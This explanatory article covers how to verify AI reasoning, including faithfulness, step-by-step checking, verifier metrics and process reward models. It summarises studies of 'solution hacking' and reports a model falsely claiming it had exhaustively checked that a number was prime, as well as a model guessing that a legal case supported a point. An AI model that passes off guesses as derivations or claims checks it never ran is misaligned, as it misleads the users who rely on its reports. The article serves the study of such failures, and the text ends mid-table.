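# How to verify the reasoning behind an AI's conclusion

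## What does it mean to verify an AI's reasoning?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, usually write out the steps that lead to an answer, such as a diagnosis, a calculation or a recommendation. The answer is the *conclusion*, and the written steps are the *reasoning trace*. A trace can come before the conclusion, which researchers call a chain of thought, or after it, as an explanation. Verifying the reasoning means judging the trace as well as the conclusion. The *verifier* can be a person, a second model or a program.

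Fluency is a poor guide to whether an AI's reasoning is correct. *From Small to Large* (2026), a test of language models on medical questions, compares two Qwen models' explanations for one exam question. Both explanations were confident and had the same length and form, but they differed on a single anatomical fact that decided the answer. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a misleading passage in graduate economics questions cut the share of correct answers across 38 models from 62.2% to 49.1% but did not change the form of the explanations.

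### An example: the November returns

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, describe a company that sells products online and suspects quality problems. It wants to know how many distinct products bought in November came back. An analyst uploads the order records to an AI assistant and asks how many "items" from November customers returned to the seller. Two orders fit. With made-up dates and quantities, they look like this:

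| Order date | Product | Quantity | Order status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 November | A | 2 | Returned to seller |
| 21 November | B | 3 | Returned to seller |

The assistant's trace, in simplified form, has four steps:

1. Keep the orders placed in November.
2. Of these, keep the orders with the status "Returned to seller".
3. Add up the quantities: 2 + 3 = 5.
4. Answer: 5 items.

The analyst meant distinct products, so the correct answer is 2. Both filters and the addition are right. The error is in step 3, in the choice of what to count. "Item" can mean a unit or a product, and the AI counted units without noting the ambiguity. The analyst reads the explanation, skims the code and accepts the 5. He discovers the mistake only when he compares his figure with those of two colleagues who did the analysis themselves. These characters are hypothetical, but Code Interpreter, OpenAI's data-analysis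 tool, made this error on a dataset of Amazon orders, and Gu and colleagues later showed it to working analysts.

### Truth, support and faithfulness

Verifying an AI's reasoning can mean checking whether its conclusion is true, whether its written argument supports that conclusion, or whether that argument is what led the model to it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these as answer accuracy, validity and faithfulness, and each needs its own evidence.

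Whether a conclusion is true depends on the world or the data. Two products came back, so "5" is the wrong answer to the analyst's question, regardless of the reasoning before it in the trace.

Whether reasoning supports a conclusion depends on its steps. A step is *sound* if it is true or follows from the steps before it, and an argument is sound if all its steps are. Nwadike and colleagues also ask that the steps be consistent with one another and with the conclusion, and they prefer mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic, to a reader's sense that the text is plausible. An argument can survive a bad step if the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If the conclusion does depend on it, the error is *load-bearing*, like the one in step 3 of the November trace.

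*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the trace reflects what led the model to its conclusion. The assistant in the example writes and runs code, then explains in ordinary language what it did. Suppose the assistant had written "I counted the returned products" when the code summed the quantity column. A reader who checked only the explanation would be checking reasoning that didn't produce the 5.

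A trace can pass on support and fail on faithfulness, or the other way round. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a faithfulness benchmark, instructs its AI judge to count a trace with a wrong step as faithful if the model really reasoned that way. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) describes two further mismatches. A model can write steps that are easy for an outsider to check but don't affect its answer. Its answer can also depend heavily on steps that are too vague to check.

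Reading a reasoning trace closely cannot show whether it is faithful. Testing that requires experiments on the model, such as changing a step to see whether the answer changes. Many studies deliberately do not assess faithfulness. For example, Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026) state in *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that their rating scale covers the quality of the written reasoning, not its faithfulness.

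### Right and wrong answers, sound and unsound arguments

A conclusion can be true or false, and the reasoning may or may not support it, which gives four combinations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, call them near ideal, lucky guess, near-miss and fully bad. The table shows how many solutions fell into each group in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026). In that study, three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) wrote numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard exam questions. Physicists marked 174 of the 237 solutions, two AI models marked all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements.

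| | Sound argument | Unsound argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Near ideal: the steps establish the answer (130) | Lucky guess: the answer is right, but at least one step is not sound (24) |
| **Wrong answer** | Near-miss: careful work that ends in a wrong answer (0) | Fully bad: a faulty step and a wrong answer (83) |

The zero follows from the definition, because steps that are all true, or follow from true ones, cannot lead to a false conclusion. A looser definition allows near-misses. Wang and colleagues score the process from 0 to 1, so a good derivation with a slip at the end can still count as largely valid. An argument can also be sound but answer the wrong question. The November trace, for example, would be correct if the analyst had wanted units. Finally, the answer key may be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the exam's questions and found 16 whose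 official answer was wrong or physically defective.

About one in six of the right answers, 24 in all, have an error somewhere in the steps. Most of these answers did not depend on the error. Eight errors occurred in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra that did not affect the result. In the other two cases, the model relied on the error to reach its answer. One question asked whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered "lowers", but it argued from a fall in the amplitude of the vibration, when the frequency falls because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. The model claimed that two of the values were identical, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both lie below 14, so the count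 was still right, but the same claim would have produced a wrong count if the threshold had been between the two values.

Two cases in 237 are too few to estimate how common such luck is, and the rate depends on what a study counts as unsound. Yeadon and colleagues did not mark a step as false just because the model left out a proof. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard. The researchers took correct solutions to mathematics problems and spoiled the reasoning while keeping the answer. They removed a premise or an essential step, shuffled the steps, or substituted a circular argument. They also included control solutions whose answer and reasoning were both good or both bad. A verifier that only solves the problem and compares answers will do well on the controls and fail on the spoiled solutions. Nine AI models each graded at least 90% of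 the controls correctly. On the spoiled solutions, the best of them, Claude Fable 5, graded 83.4% correctly and GPT-5 only 51.6%. On a set of easier problems, 195 people recognised 74.5% of the spoiled solutions as flawed.

A verifier can also be too strict and reject a sound method because it is unfamiliar. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) look at the role a technique plays in the argument. Trying candidate solutions to an equation is legitimate if the search covers every possibility, but stopping at the first candidate that fits one condition, before ruling out the others, is a shortcut.

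### Why a right answer may not be enough

An analyst who needs one figure, once, and has confirmed it by other means can ignore the assistant's argument, because the figure is right however the assistant reached it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* traces a version of this idea to Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates points out that a true belief about the road to Larissa gets a traveller there just as well as knowledge does. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski similarly observes that a good cup of coffee is no better for having come out of a reliable machine, which is hard to dispute for a single cup.

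Someone who will use the assistant again has a reason to check its reasoning even when the answer is right. Suppose an analyst asks how many distinct products customers returned in November, when they returned one unit of product A and one of product B. The assistant adds the units, 1 + 1, and answers 2, which is correct. In December customers return three units of a single product, and the same procedure gives 3 instead of 1. Only checking the steps in November could have exposed the flaw before it did harm. Using the trace to predict later errors assumes that the assistant will work the same way next time and that the trace shows how it worked the first time. A person who otherwise cares only about results therefore has reason to care whether the trace is faithful.

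The same problem has higher stakes in medicine. Agha and colleagues warn that a model which reaches the correct diagnosis by matching patterns can fail without warning when a patient has unusual symptoms or the record is incomplete. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to this. The researchers replaced the correct option in 68 multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the other answers", which a clinician confirmed was now the right choice. They argued that the questions still required the same medical reasoning, so a model that reasons should do as well as before. All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.7% to 83.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.7%. The models date from early 2025 or before. Ruling out every listed option is also arguably harder than recognising a good one, so pattern matching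 may not explain the whole drop. Still, the original scores did not show how differently the two models would cope with the change.

### Three ways to check

In an *output check*, the checker examines only the conclusion, either judging whether it is plausible or comparing it with a *reference answer*, which is an answer the checker takes to be correct. Five returns in a month is unremarkable, so that figure would probably pass a plausibility check. Comparing it with a colleague's figure of 2 would reveal the mismatch but not its cause. If every quantity had been 1, even that comparison would have revealed no problem.

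In *process verification*, the verifier checks each step, and may rerun the code or compare the step with the data. This would confirm the two filters and the addition, but whether it catches step 3 depends on what the verifier knows. A verifier who has only the analyst's prompt can accept the assistant's reading of "items" and pass all four steps, while one who knows that the company wants to count faulty products has reason to question step 3.

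*Adversarial challenge* asks a person or a model to argue against the conclusion or find a flaw in it. A challenger might argue that "items" means products and that the answer is 2, which would expose the hidden choice so that the analyst, who knows what the question meant, can settle it. But a challenger also has a motive to attack sound steps. For example, it might object that the filter should use the date of the return instead of the date of the order, and someone has to see that this objection fails. If the challenger also reads "items" as units, it may check the filters and the arithmetic and find no errors.

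### How to score a verifier

Suppose a verifier reviews 20 AI analyses, of which 10 contain an error and 10 are sound.

| | Verifier flags an error | Verifier passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 flawed analyses | 8 | 2 |
| 10 sound analyses | 4 | 6 |

*Sensitivity*, which many papers call recall, is the share of flawed cases that the verifier flags, here 8 of 10, or 0.8. *Specificity* is the share of sound cases that it passes, here 6 of 10, or 0.6. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two, here 0.7. Guessing at random would score about 0.5.

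Sensitivity and specificity can each mislead when reported alone. A verifier that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but is useless. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of eight models that Yeadon and colleagues tested as verifiers, came close to this when working without a reference answer, flagging 94.5% of the physics solutions. Its sensitivity of 0.972 was the highest of the eight, but its specificity was 0.078 and its balanced accuracy was 0.525, barely above chance.

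How often a flag is right also depends on how common errors are. If the verifier in the table checks 100 analyses, of which 10 are flawed, it will flag 8 of the flawed ones and 36 of the sound ones, so fewer than one flag in five points to a real error. Its passes are more informative. Of the 56 analyses it passes, 2 are flawed, which is under 4%, compared with 10% before the check.

*Localisation* means naming the step where the first error occurs, which none of these figures measures. If the verifier names the right step in 5 of the 8 flawed analyses it flagged, its localisation score is 5 out of 10, because the two errors it missed also count as failures. In the November example, a verifier that says "something is wrong with this 5" has detected the error, while one that says "step 3 adds units" has also located it, so the analyst knows what to fix. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) asked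 models to judge the answer, the process and the location of the first error separately, and found that their performance fell most on location when the derivation looked unfamiliar.

People also find it hard to locate the first error in a solution. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators marked the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but they agreed 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. A verifier's low score for locating errors may therefore partly reflect disagreement about where the error is, as well as the verifier's own mistakes.

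## What can a check of the answer alone detect?

Checking only the answer can show that a conclusion is wrong, and sometimes that it is right. A checker can judge whether the answer is plausible, compare it with a reference answer, run the model again to see whether the answer changes, or confirm that a cited source exists. Each check relies on an assumption about the errors it is meant to catch.

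### What the common checks assume

Reading an answer for plausibility can catch an error only if the answer looks wrong to someone who knows the subject. It would catch a negative number of returns, or more returns than orders, but it works poorly when the fault is an omission. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, experts rated AI answers about radiology reports and at first disagreed about one answer on a trauma case. After an audit showed that the answer omitted something critical to safety, they all rated it inaccurate.

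Comparing an answer with a reference assumes that the reference is right. In their study of shortcuts in science problems, Ren and colleagues found that about 3% of the problems they sampled had a wrong reference answer or an impossible statement. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) used 123 questions from the Spanish medical residency exam for which physicians had published commentaries. On 15 of them, the physician's answer differed from the official one. A loose matching rule can also accept wrong answers. Ren and colleagues accept a number within 5% of the reference, which suits a measured quantity but would let 103 pass as a count of 100. Someone with a new question usually has no reference answer, and the nearest substitute is an independent analysis, like the colleagues' figures in the November example.

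Checking an answer by running the model again assumes that errors vary from run to run. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) state in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* that flawed steps tend to be specific to one attempt, while correct steps recur. This is reasonable for slips in arithmetic but not for a misreading, because ten runs that all take "items" to mean units will all return 5.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 medical exam questions, asking each question ten times. On average, GPT-4o-mini gave its most common answer to a question in 92% of runs, but only 79% of its answers were right, so in at least 13% of runs it gave its most common answer and was wrong. For OpenBioLLM, the weakest of the six, the figure is at least 18%. When a model answered the same question twice, the clinical factors it cited overlapped by less than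 15% on average, although different wordings of the same factor may partly explain the low overlap. Agreement among different models is better evidence than agreement among one model's runs only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Checking that a cited source exists catches invented citations but not irrelevant ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that models tested on an exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal tended to cite both irrelevant and non-existent legal provisions. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning* (2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 was asked whether the case *Lovern v. Edwards* supported a point about summary judgment. Its trace includes a note that the full text was not available, then a guess based on what lawyers usually cite the case for, and its answer was yes. Searching for the case name would not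 reveal the guess, so someone has to read the case to check whether it supports the point.

### When checking the answer is enough

Some questions set conditions that anyone can test on the answer itself. In one problem that Ren and colleagues describe, a model receives a 32-digit number and must find the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. One model took the sixth root of the number, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied groups of primes until the product matched. The same method works by hand on a smaller problem, such as finding two consecutive primes whose product is 10,403. The square root is just under 102, and the primes on either side, 101 and 103, multiply to 10,403.

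Every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so if six primes multiply to the given number, no other six can. A checker can therefore prove the answer, regardless of how the model found it, by confirming that the product is correct, that all six numbers are prime, and that no other prime lies between them.

Passing the check is little evidence of how the model will do on the next problem. The search worked because consecutive primes of this size lie close to the sixth root. If the six primes had differed greatly in size, the same search would have found nothing, though that failure would be visible because no product would match.

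An output check is conclusive only if it covers every condition in the question. Another model in the same study had to find a formula for a sequence that begins 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9. It guessed that each term is the position in the sequence multiplied by some constant and rounded down. From the tenth term, 16, it estimated a constant of about 1.6, then chose the golden ratio, about 1.618, because it fitted. But 1.6 and the golden ratio give the same first twelve terms and first differ at the thirteenth, where 1.6 gives 20 and the golden ratio gives 21. Matching the listed terms therefore cannot establish the formula. Claims about a maximum have the same problem. A checker can measure a route proposed as the longest, but the measurement does not rule out a longer one.

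The checker also has to perform the test, not just read that the model did. One model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number equals 23 × 23 × 1,867. An AI auditor accepted this claim, while a human expert did the arithmetic and found the error.

### Solution hacking

Although the prime search gives a provably right answer, Ren and colleagues count it as a failure. They call it *solution hacking*: the model reaches the right answer, but at an essential step it replaces the ability that the problem should test with a shortcut that experts would not accept as a way of using that ability. They ask three questions about a suspected case:

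- Does the shortcut replace the step that the problem is there to test?
- Does it avoid the tested ability, or use that ability in an unexpected way?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

Typical shortcuts are numerical search, stopping an enumeration at the first match, extrapolating from a few cases, and guessing a formula or an answer and then checking that it fits.

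The researchers collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from olympiads and Humanity's Last Exam, along with 603 solutions to easier problems. Three AI models voted on whether each solution used a shortcut, and no model judged its own work. They flagged 2.2% of solutions to the easier problems, 28.3% of those to the olympiad problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam. These percentages are of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, although the definition of a shortcut covers only solutions with right answers. Among right answers to the harder problems, the share flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. The table gives the results for five of the eleven models.

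| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers flagged as shortcuts | Right answers without a flagged shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Removing the flagged answers changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 has the most right answers, but Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have more right answers that are not flagged. Newer models do not always take fewer shortcuts. On the same problems, the flagged share of Claude Opus solutions fell from 50.3% with version 4.5 to 20.4% with 4.7, then rose to 35.2% with 4.8.

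To test the detector, 21 experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions without seeing its verdicts, with one expert per solution. The detector flagged 61% of the shortcuts the experts confirmed and 17% of the solutions they considered clean, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.72.

The detector missed 40 shortcuts and raised only 32 false alarms, so Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the researchers deliberately filled the sample with suspected shortcuts. If 10% of solutions contained a shortcut, a detector with these error rates would flag about 21% of solutions. The low rate on easy problems suggests that the detector raises fewer false alarms there, so its error rates probably vary with the material. However, there is separate evidence of undercounting. When the researchers used the experts' labels to correct an earlier detector's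 verdicts, the estimated rate for the three strongest models rose in every subject, including from about 13% to 22% in physics.

The researchers also tried to prevent shortcuts by changing the instructions. The strictest instructions required the model to name its method before starting, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and decline to answer if any key step was a guess. On a set of hard mathematics problems, these instructions cut accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the models declined to answer 27.3% of the time. The share of answers that were right and free of a flagged shortcut fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%.

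Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts. But the instruction also reduced the share of apparently good work by six percentage points. A gentler version, which asked the model to prove that its answer was the only possible one, did better on competition mathematics, raising the share of right answers without a flagged shortcut from 51.9% to 56.2%. Some of the shortcuts there were evidently unnecessary, since the models could produce a proper derivation when asked.

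### Is an unorthodox method a failure of reasoning?

The definition of solution hacking covers both a model that fails to establish its answer and one that establishes it without using the skill the examiner wanted to test.

Someone who wanted the factors would have no reason to reject the prime search, but an examiner who wanted to know whether the model understands number theory would. Ren and colleagues object that the search verifies only that the candidate matches the given product. For a product of primes, though, a match is sufficient proof, so the solution arguably passes their own third question.

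A chemistry solution in the same study has the more serious fault. The model had to identify a thallium salt from its metal content, 81% by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, found that the figure matched, and stopped. The answer is right, but the solution gives the reader no reason to exclude alternatives such as thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%), because the model did not calculate their metal content.

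Recall from memory is harder to classify. One model, asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope, abandoned its derivation and wrote that it remembered the curve as a parabola: "I've seen this." An engineer might legitimately take the same result from a textbook. But a reader of the trace can't tell whether the memory is correct without looking up the curve.

Ren and colleagues accept that their concept applies only to questions meant to test a derivation. Before they adjusted the detector, it flagged 75.5% of answers to recall questions, which are meant to be answered from memory. So for someone reviewing an analysis at work, the 37.4% is not the share of answers without adequate support. It includes wrong answers and some answers reached by methods that work but that an examiner would not want.

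Checking the steps is also an unreliable way to detect shortcuts. An AI step checker flagged 85% of 109 correct answers that used shortcuts, but it also flagged 53% of 117 that didn't, because of small errors in individual steps. A shortcut can pass this check because a numerical search can avoid the derivation without containing a wrong step.

### Olympiad solutions marked by people

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined whether each step of a model's solution follows from the problem and the steps before it. They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, write solutions to 146 competition problems with definite answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience marked the reasoning in three rounds, with a different person reviewing each round.

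| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| High-school olympiad problems from an online forum | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly, but only 39.7% of the solutions had sound reasoning. A checker who compared only answers with the key would have passed 59 solutions that the annotators rejected, about half of those with right answers. Among the flawed solutions in the full dataset, which also includes proofs, the most common faults were logical fallacies (59.8%) and guessing (34.1%).

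That rate of one half is much higher than the one in six that Yeadon and colleagues found for physics. Guo and colleagues tested older models, but they also applied a stricter standard than the physicists did. Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, distinguish between right conclusions drawn from false premises and those drawn from incomplete premises. Guo and colleagues count both as unsound, since a logical gap is enough to fail a solution. The annotators in the olympiad study could also see the official solutions and the results of an automatic check, which may have influenced their judgement.

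*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model reaching the right answer through a bad argument. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has a different weight. The task is to find the smallest number of weighings on a balance that will identify it. The model begins by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. Genuine coins would also tilt the balance, with 3 grams against 8, so the tilt does not show which coin is counterfeit. The model still draws conclusions from it and correctly answers "2".

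Ye and colleagues also give a simple model of such luck. Let *a* be the probability that the reasoning is valid, and *e* the probability that flawed reasoning happens to give the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the share of right answers is

*a* + *e*(1 − *a*).

Suppose *e* is 0.25, as for a blind guess among four options. If the model reasons validly on 80% of problems, it will answer 85% correctly, and about 6% of those right answers will rest on flawed reasoning. If it reasons validly on only 20%, it will answer 40% correctly, and half of those right answers will rest on flawed reasoning. A right answer is therefore less likely to rest on valid reasoning when the problem is hard, even if guessing is no more likely to succeed than on an easy problem.

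The form of the answer affects *e*, because a small whole number is easier to guess than a long formula. This may be why Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a difficult physics test whose answers are formulas, compared with 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

### Right answers in medicine

On multiple-choice medical exams, a model can choose the right diagnosis while misunderstanding the alternatives. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues asked four open models, small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware, to explain why they accepted or rejected each option. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, compared these explanations with physicians' commentaries on 108 questions. Depending on which of the four models answered, 13% to 38% of the right answers came with an unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option.

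One question described a former smoker with chronic lung disease whose fingertips had recently become swollen, a sign called clubbing. MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer. It rejected pulmonary fibrosis because fibrosis supposedly does not usually cause clubbing, but fibrosis is a classic cause. The physician's reason was that the other conditions do not produce clubbing so suddenly. A doctor who accepted MedGemma's explanation along with its answer would learn something false that could affect a later patient's diagnosis.

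The models' confidence didn't help distinguish right answers with sound reasons from those with unsound ones, because it was about the same for both. The 13% to 38% range warrants some caution because no physician checked the judging model's verdicts, and the researchers found that it sometimes marked good reasons as wrong when an option contained a negative. The answer also doesn't necessarily depend on an unsound reason for rejecting one option, because the evidence for the correct option may have been enough.

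*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) gives contrary evidence. It scored ten models on their diagnoses of hospital patients and on the clinical reasoning they gave. Reasoning scored high if it used the patient's data and closely matched an expert panel's reasoning. In 3,033 combinations of case and model, the two scores never differed by three points or more. This shows that good diagnoses tended to come with good explanations on these cases. The study also concludes that the result rules out superficial pattern matching, but the scores do not measure whether the explanations were faithful.

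A checker can sometimes expose a shortcut from answers alone by withholding evidence the model should need. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the accompanying medical image. GPT-5 answered 66.3% correctly with the image and 37.7% without it, which is still above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually declined to answer, which is the better response.

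In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the public questions from a chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, the model scored higher than the leading image-reading models and, on average, more than 10% higher than radiologists. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. Checking its answers against the key would not have revealed that it had never processed an X-ray.

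## How is reasoning checked step by step, and how often is the error found?

Eight AI verifiers checked the steps of solutions to hard physics questions. The best one flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and passed 96% of the sound ones. Verifiers are much worse at identifying which step is wrong, and giving them the right answer does not help them find errors in reasoning that reaches it.

### The procedure

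The trace first has to be split into steps. Yeadon and colleagues told the models to number their steps and put one logical operation in each. A program can split a trace written in ordinary prose. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits clinical recommendations at punctuation marks.

The verifier also needs a rule for what counts as an error. Yeadon and colleagues define an error as a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. Correctly applying conservation of energy and then dropping it because it doesn't help is exploration, not an error, but applying the law incorrectly is an error even if the trace later abandons the approach. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is stricter about gaps. It uses the standard of a mathematics olympiad, where "X follows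 from Y" gets no credit unless the solution has justified Y.

The verifier then judges each step in light of the problem and the steps before it. One solution to a school mathematics problem, quoted in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), simplifies (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44 instead of *x* + 59. Suppose the next step sets *x* + 44 equal to a known total and solves the equation correctly. It follows from the step before but produces a wrong number. Pandit and colleagues mark such a step as incorrect because it builds on an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats the correctness of a step after an error as ill-defined, and instead labels the whole trace up to each point. Once that stretch contains an error, every longer stretch does too. Both conventions identify the same first error, which is all that many tests require the verifier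 to find.

The first error in a trace may not be the one that makes the final answer wrong. Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators an example in which step 2 uses a fall from a height of 2*R*, although the height in the problem is *R*, and a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final number. The annotators had to name step 2. Deciding which error made the answer wrong would have required a further, less reliable judgement.

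Finally, the verifier combines its verdicts on the individual steps into a verdict on the whole trace. It usually rejects the trace if any step fails and reports the earliest failure.

### How false alarms add up

Under this rule, a low rate of false alarms per step can become a high rate per trace. Suppose a verifier wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and false alarms are independent. It will pass a sound 30-step trace with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55, so it will flag about 45% of such traces. The table gives the share of sound traces flagged for other lengths and rates.

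| False alarms per sound step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

To flag no more than 10% of sound 30-step traces, the verifier would have to keep its false alarms to about 0.35% per step. In practice, false alarms are probably not independent. A verifier that wrongly flags a certain notation may flag the same trace five times and others not at all, so it would flag fewer traces than the table suggests.

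Yeadon and colleagues tested step-by-step checking by showing verifiers one step at a time, with the later steps hidden. Claude Fable 5 passed 96.7% of the sound solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 17.8%. For ten-step solutions with independent errors, those figures correspond to false alarm rates of about 0.3% and 16% per step. On average, the eight verifiers did slightly worse than when they read the whole solution at once, with a balanced accuracy of 0.614 instead of 0.637. They named the exact step containing the error in 19.6% of flawed solutions instead of 26.1%. The accumulation of false alarms across steps can't fully explain these results, because the verifiers also lost the evidence in the later steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed more sound solutions this way than when it read them whole.

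Asking for a verdict on every step can help if the verifier sees the full solution. When Pandit and colleagues did this instead of asking directly for the first error, GPT-5's balanced accuracy at finding that error rose from 0.706 to 0.767, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 0.525 to 0.661. Results for weaker models were mixed, and some got worse.

### Process reward models

A *process reward model* is trained to score steps of reasoning, typically with a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the reasoning so far is to be correct. Developers use the scores to choose among several solutions or to train other models. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to two earlier papers. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues established the modern form of the approach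 with *Let's Verify Step by Step* and PRM800K, a large collection of steps labelled by people.

Human labels are expensive, so later researchers estimated labels automatically. In the Math-Shepherd method, a model receives the trace up to a given step and finishes it several times. The step's label is based on how many of these continuations reach the known answer. If six of eight do, the estimate is 0.75.

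This estimate shows whether a step can lead to the right answer. Pandit and colleagues point out that this is different from whether the step is correct. In the physics question about the violin mute, the model argued from the wrong quantity but correctly concluded that the frequency falls. Most continuations of that argument would probably also end in "lowers", so the faulty step would get a high label. A sound step would get a low label if the problem were too hard for the model. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatic labels can be worse than labels from people or from a language model acting as judge, although keeping only labels on which different methods agree makes them more reliable.

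A trace's score is commonly either the product of its step scores or the lowest of them. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that all the steps are correct. The choice can change which solution ranks higher. Thirty steps scored 0.98 each have a product of 0.55 and a minimum of 0.98. A three-step solution scored 0.98, 0.98 and 0.6 has a product of 0.58 and a minimum of 0.6. The product ranks the short solution higher despite its doubtful step, because small chances of error accumulate over a long trace, as false alarms do.

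### What replaced them

For many purposes, general language models have overtaken these specialised scorers. An ordinary model with suitable instructions can serve as a *generative verifier*, which writes an analysis of the solution before giving a verdict. Zhou and colleagues attribute the shift to the link between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to check them. General models improve within months, but a reward model built on an older one doesn't improve with them. Reward models can also need a lot of training data, such as the 860,000 examples needed for the Qwen team's mathematics reward models.

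The change is visible on ProcessBench, a standard test of finding the first error. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes it as a set of 3,400 solutions by 12 models to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level, with errors marked by human experts. A verifier's score is the harmonic mean of the share of sound solutions it passes and the share of flawed solutions in which it locates the first error. The harmonic mean is low if either share is low, so a verifier that passes everything scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%.

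Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a trained reward model, scores 78.3% on ProcessBench. It scores 37.3% on the harder proofs that Pandit and colleagues collected, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general model less than half its size, scores 50.5% on them.

Much of the current work on reward models aims to do without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge both the steps and the outcome but rewards only its judgment of the outcome, on the idea that a model that must predict whether a solution is right will learn to follow its steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports scores 8 to 14 points above a language-model judge on ProcessBench, without step labels. Good labels still seem to matter for locating errors, however. In the comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained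 on large numbers of step labels had the best result on ProcessBench, and a model trained on rough substitutes for labels did very badly.

### Does knowing the answer help a verifier find the error?

Yeadon and colleagues, most of them physicists at Durham University, gave eight AI verifiers the physics solutions described earlier: 130 sound ones, 83 with wrong answers, and 24 with right answers but an error in the steps. The table shows how well the verifiers detected errors without a reference answer.

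| Verifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
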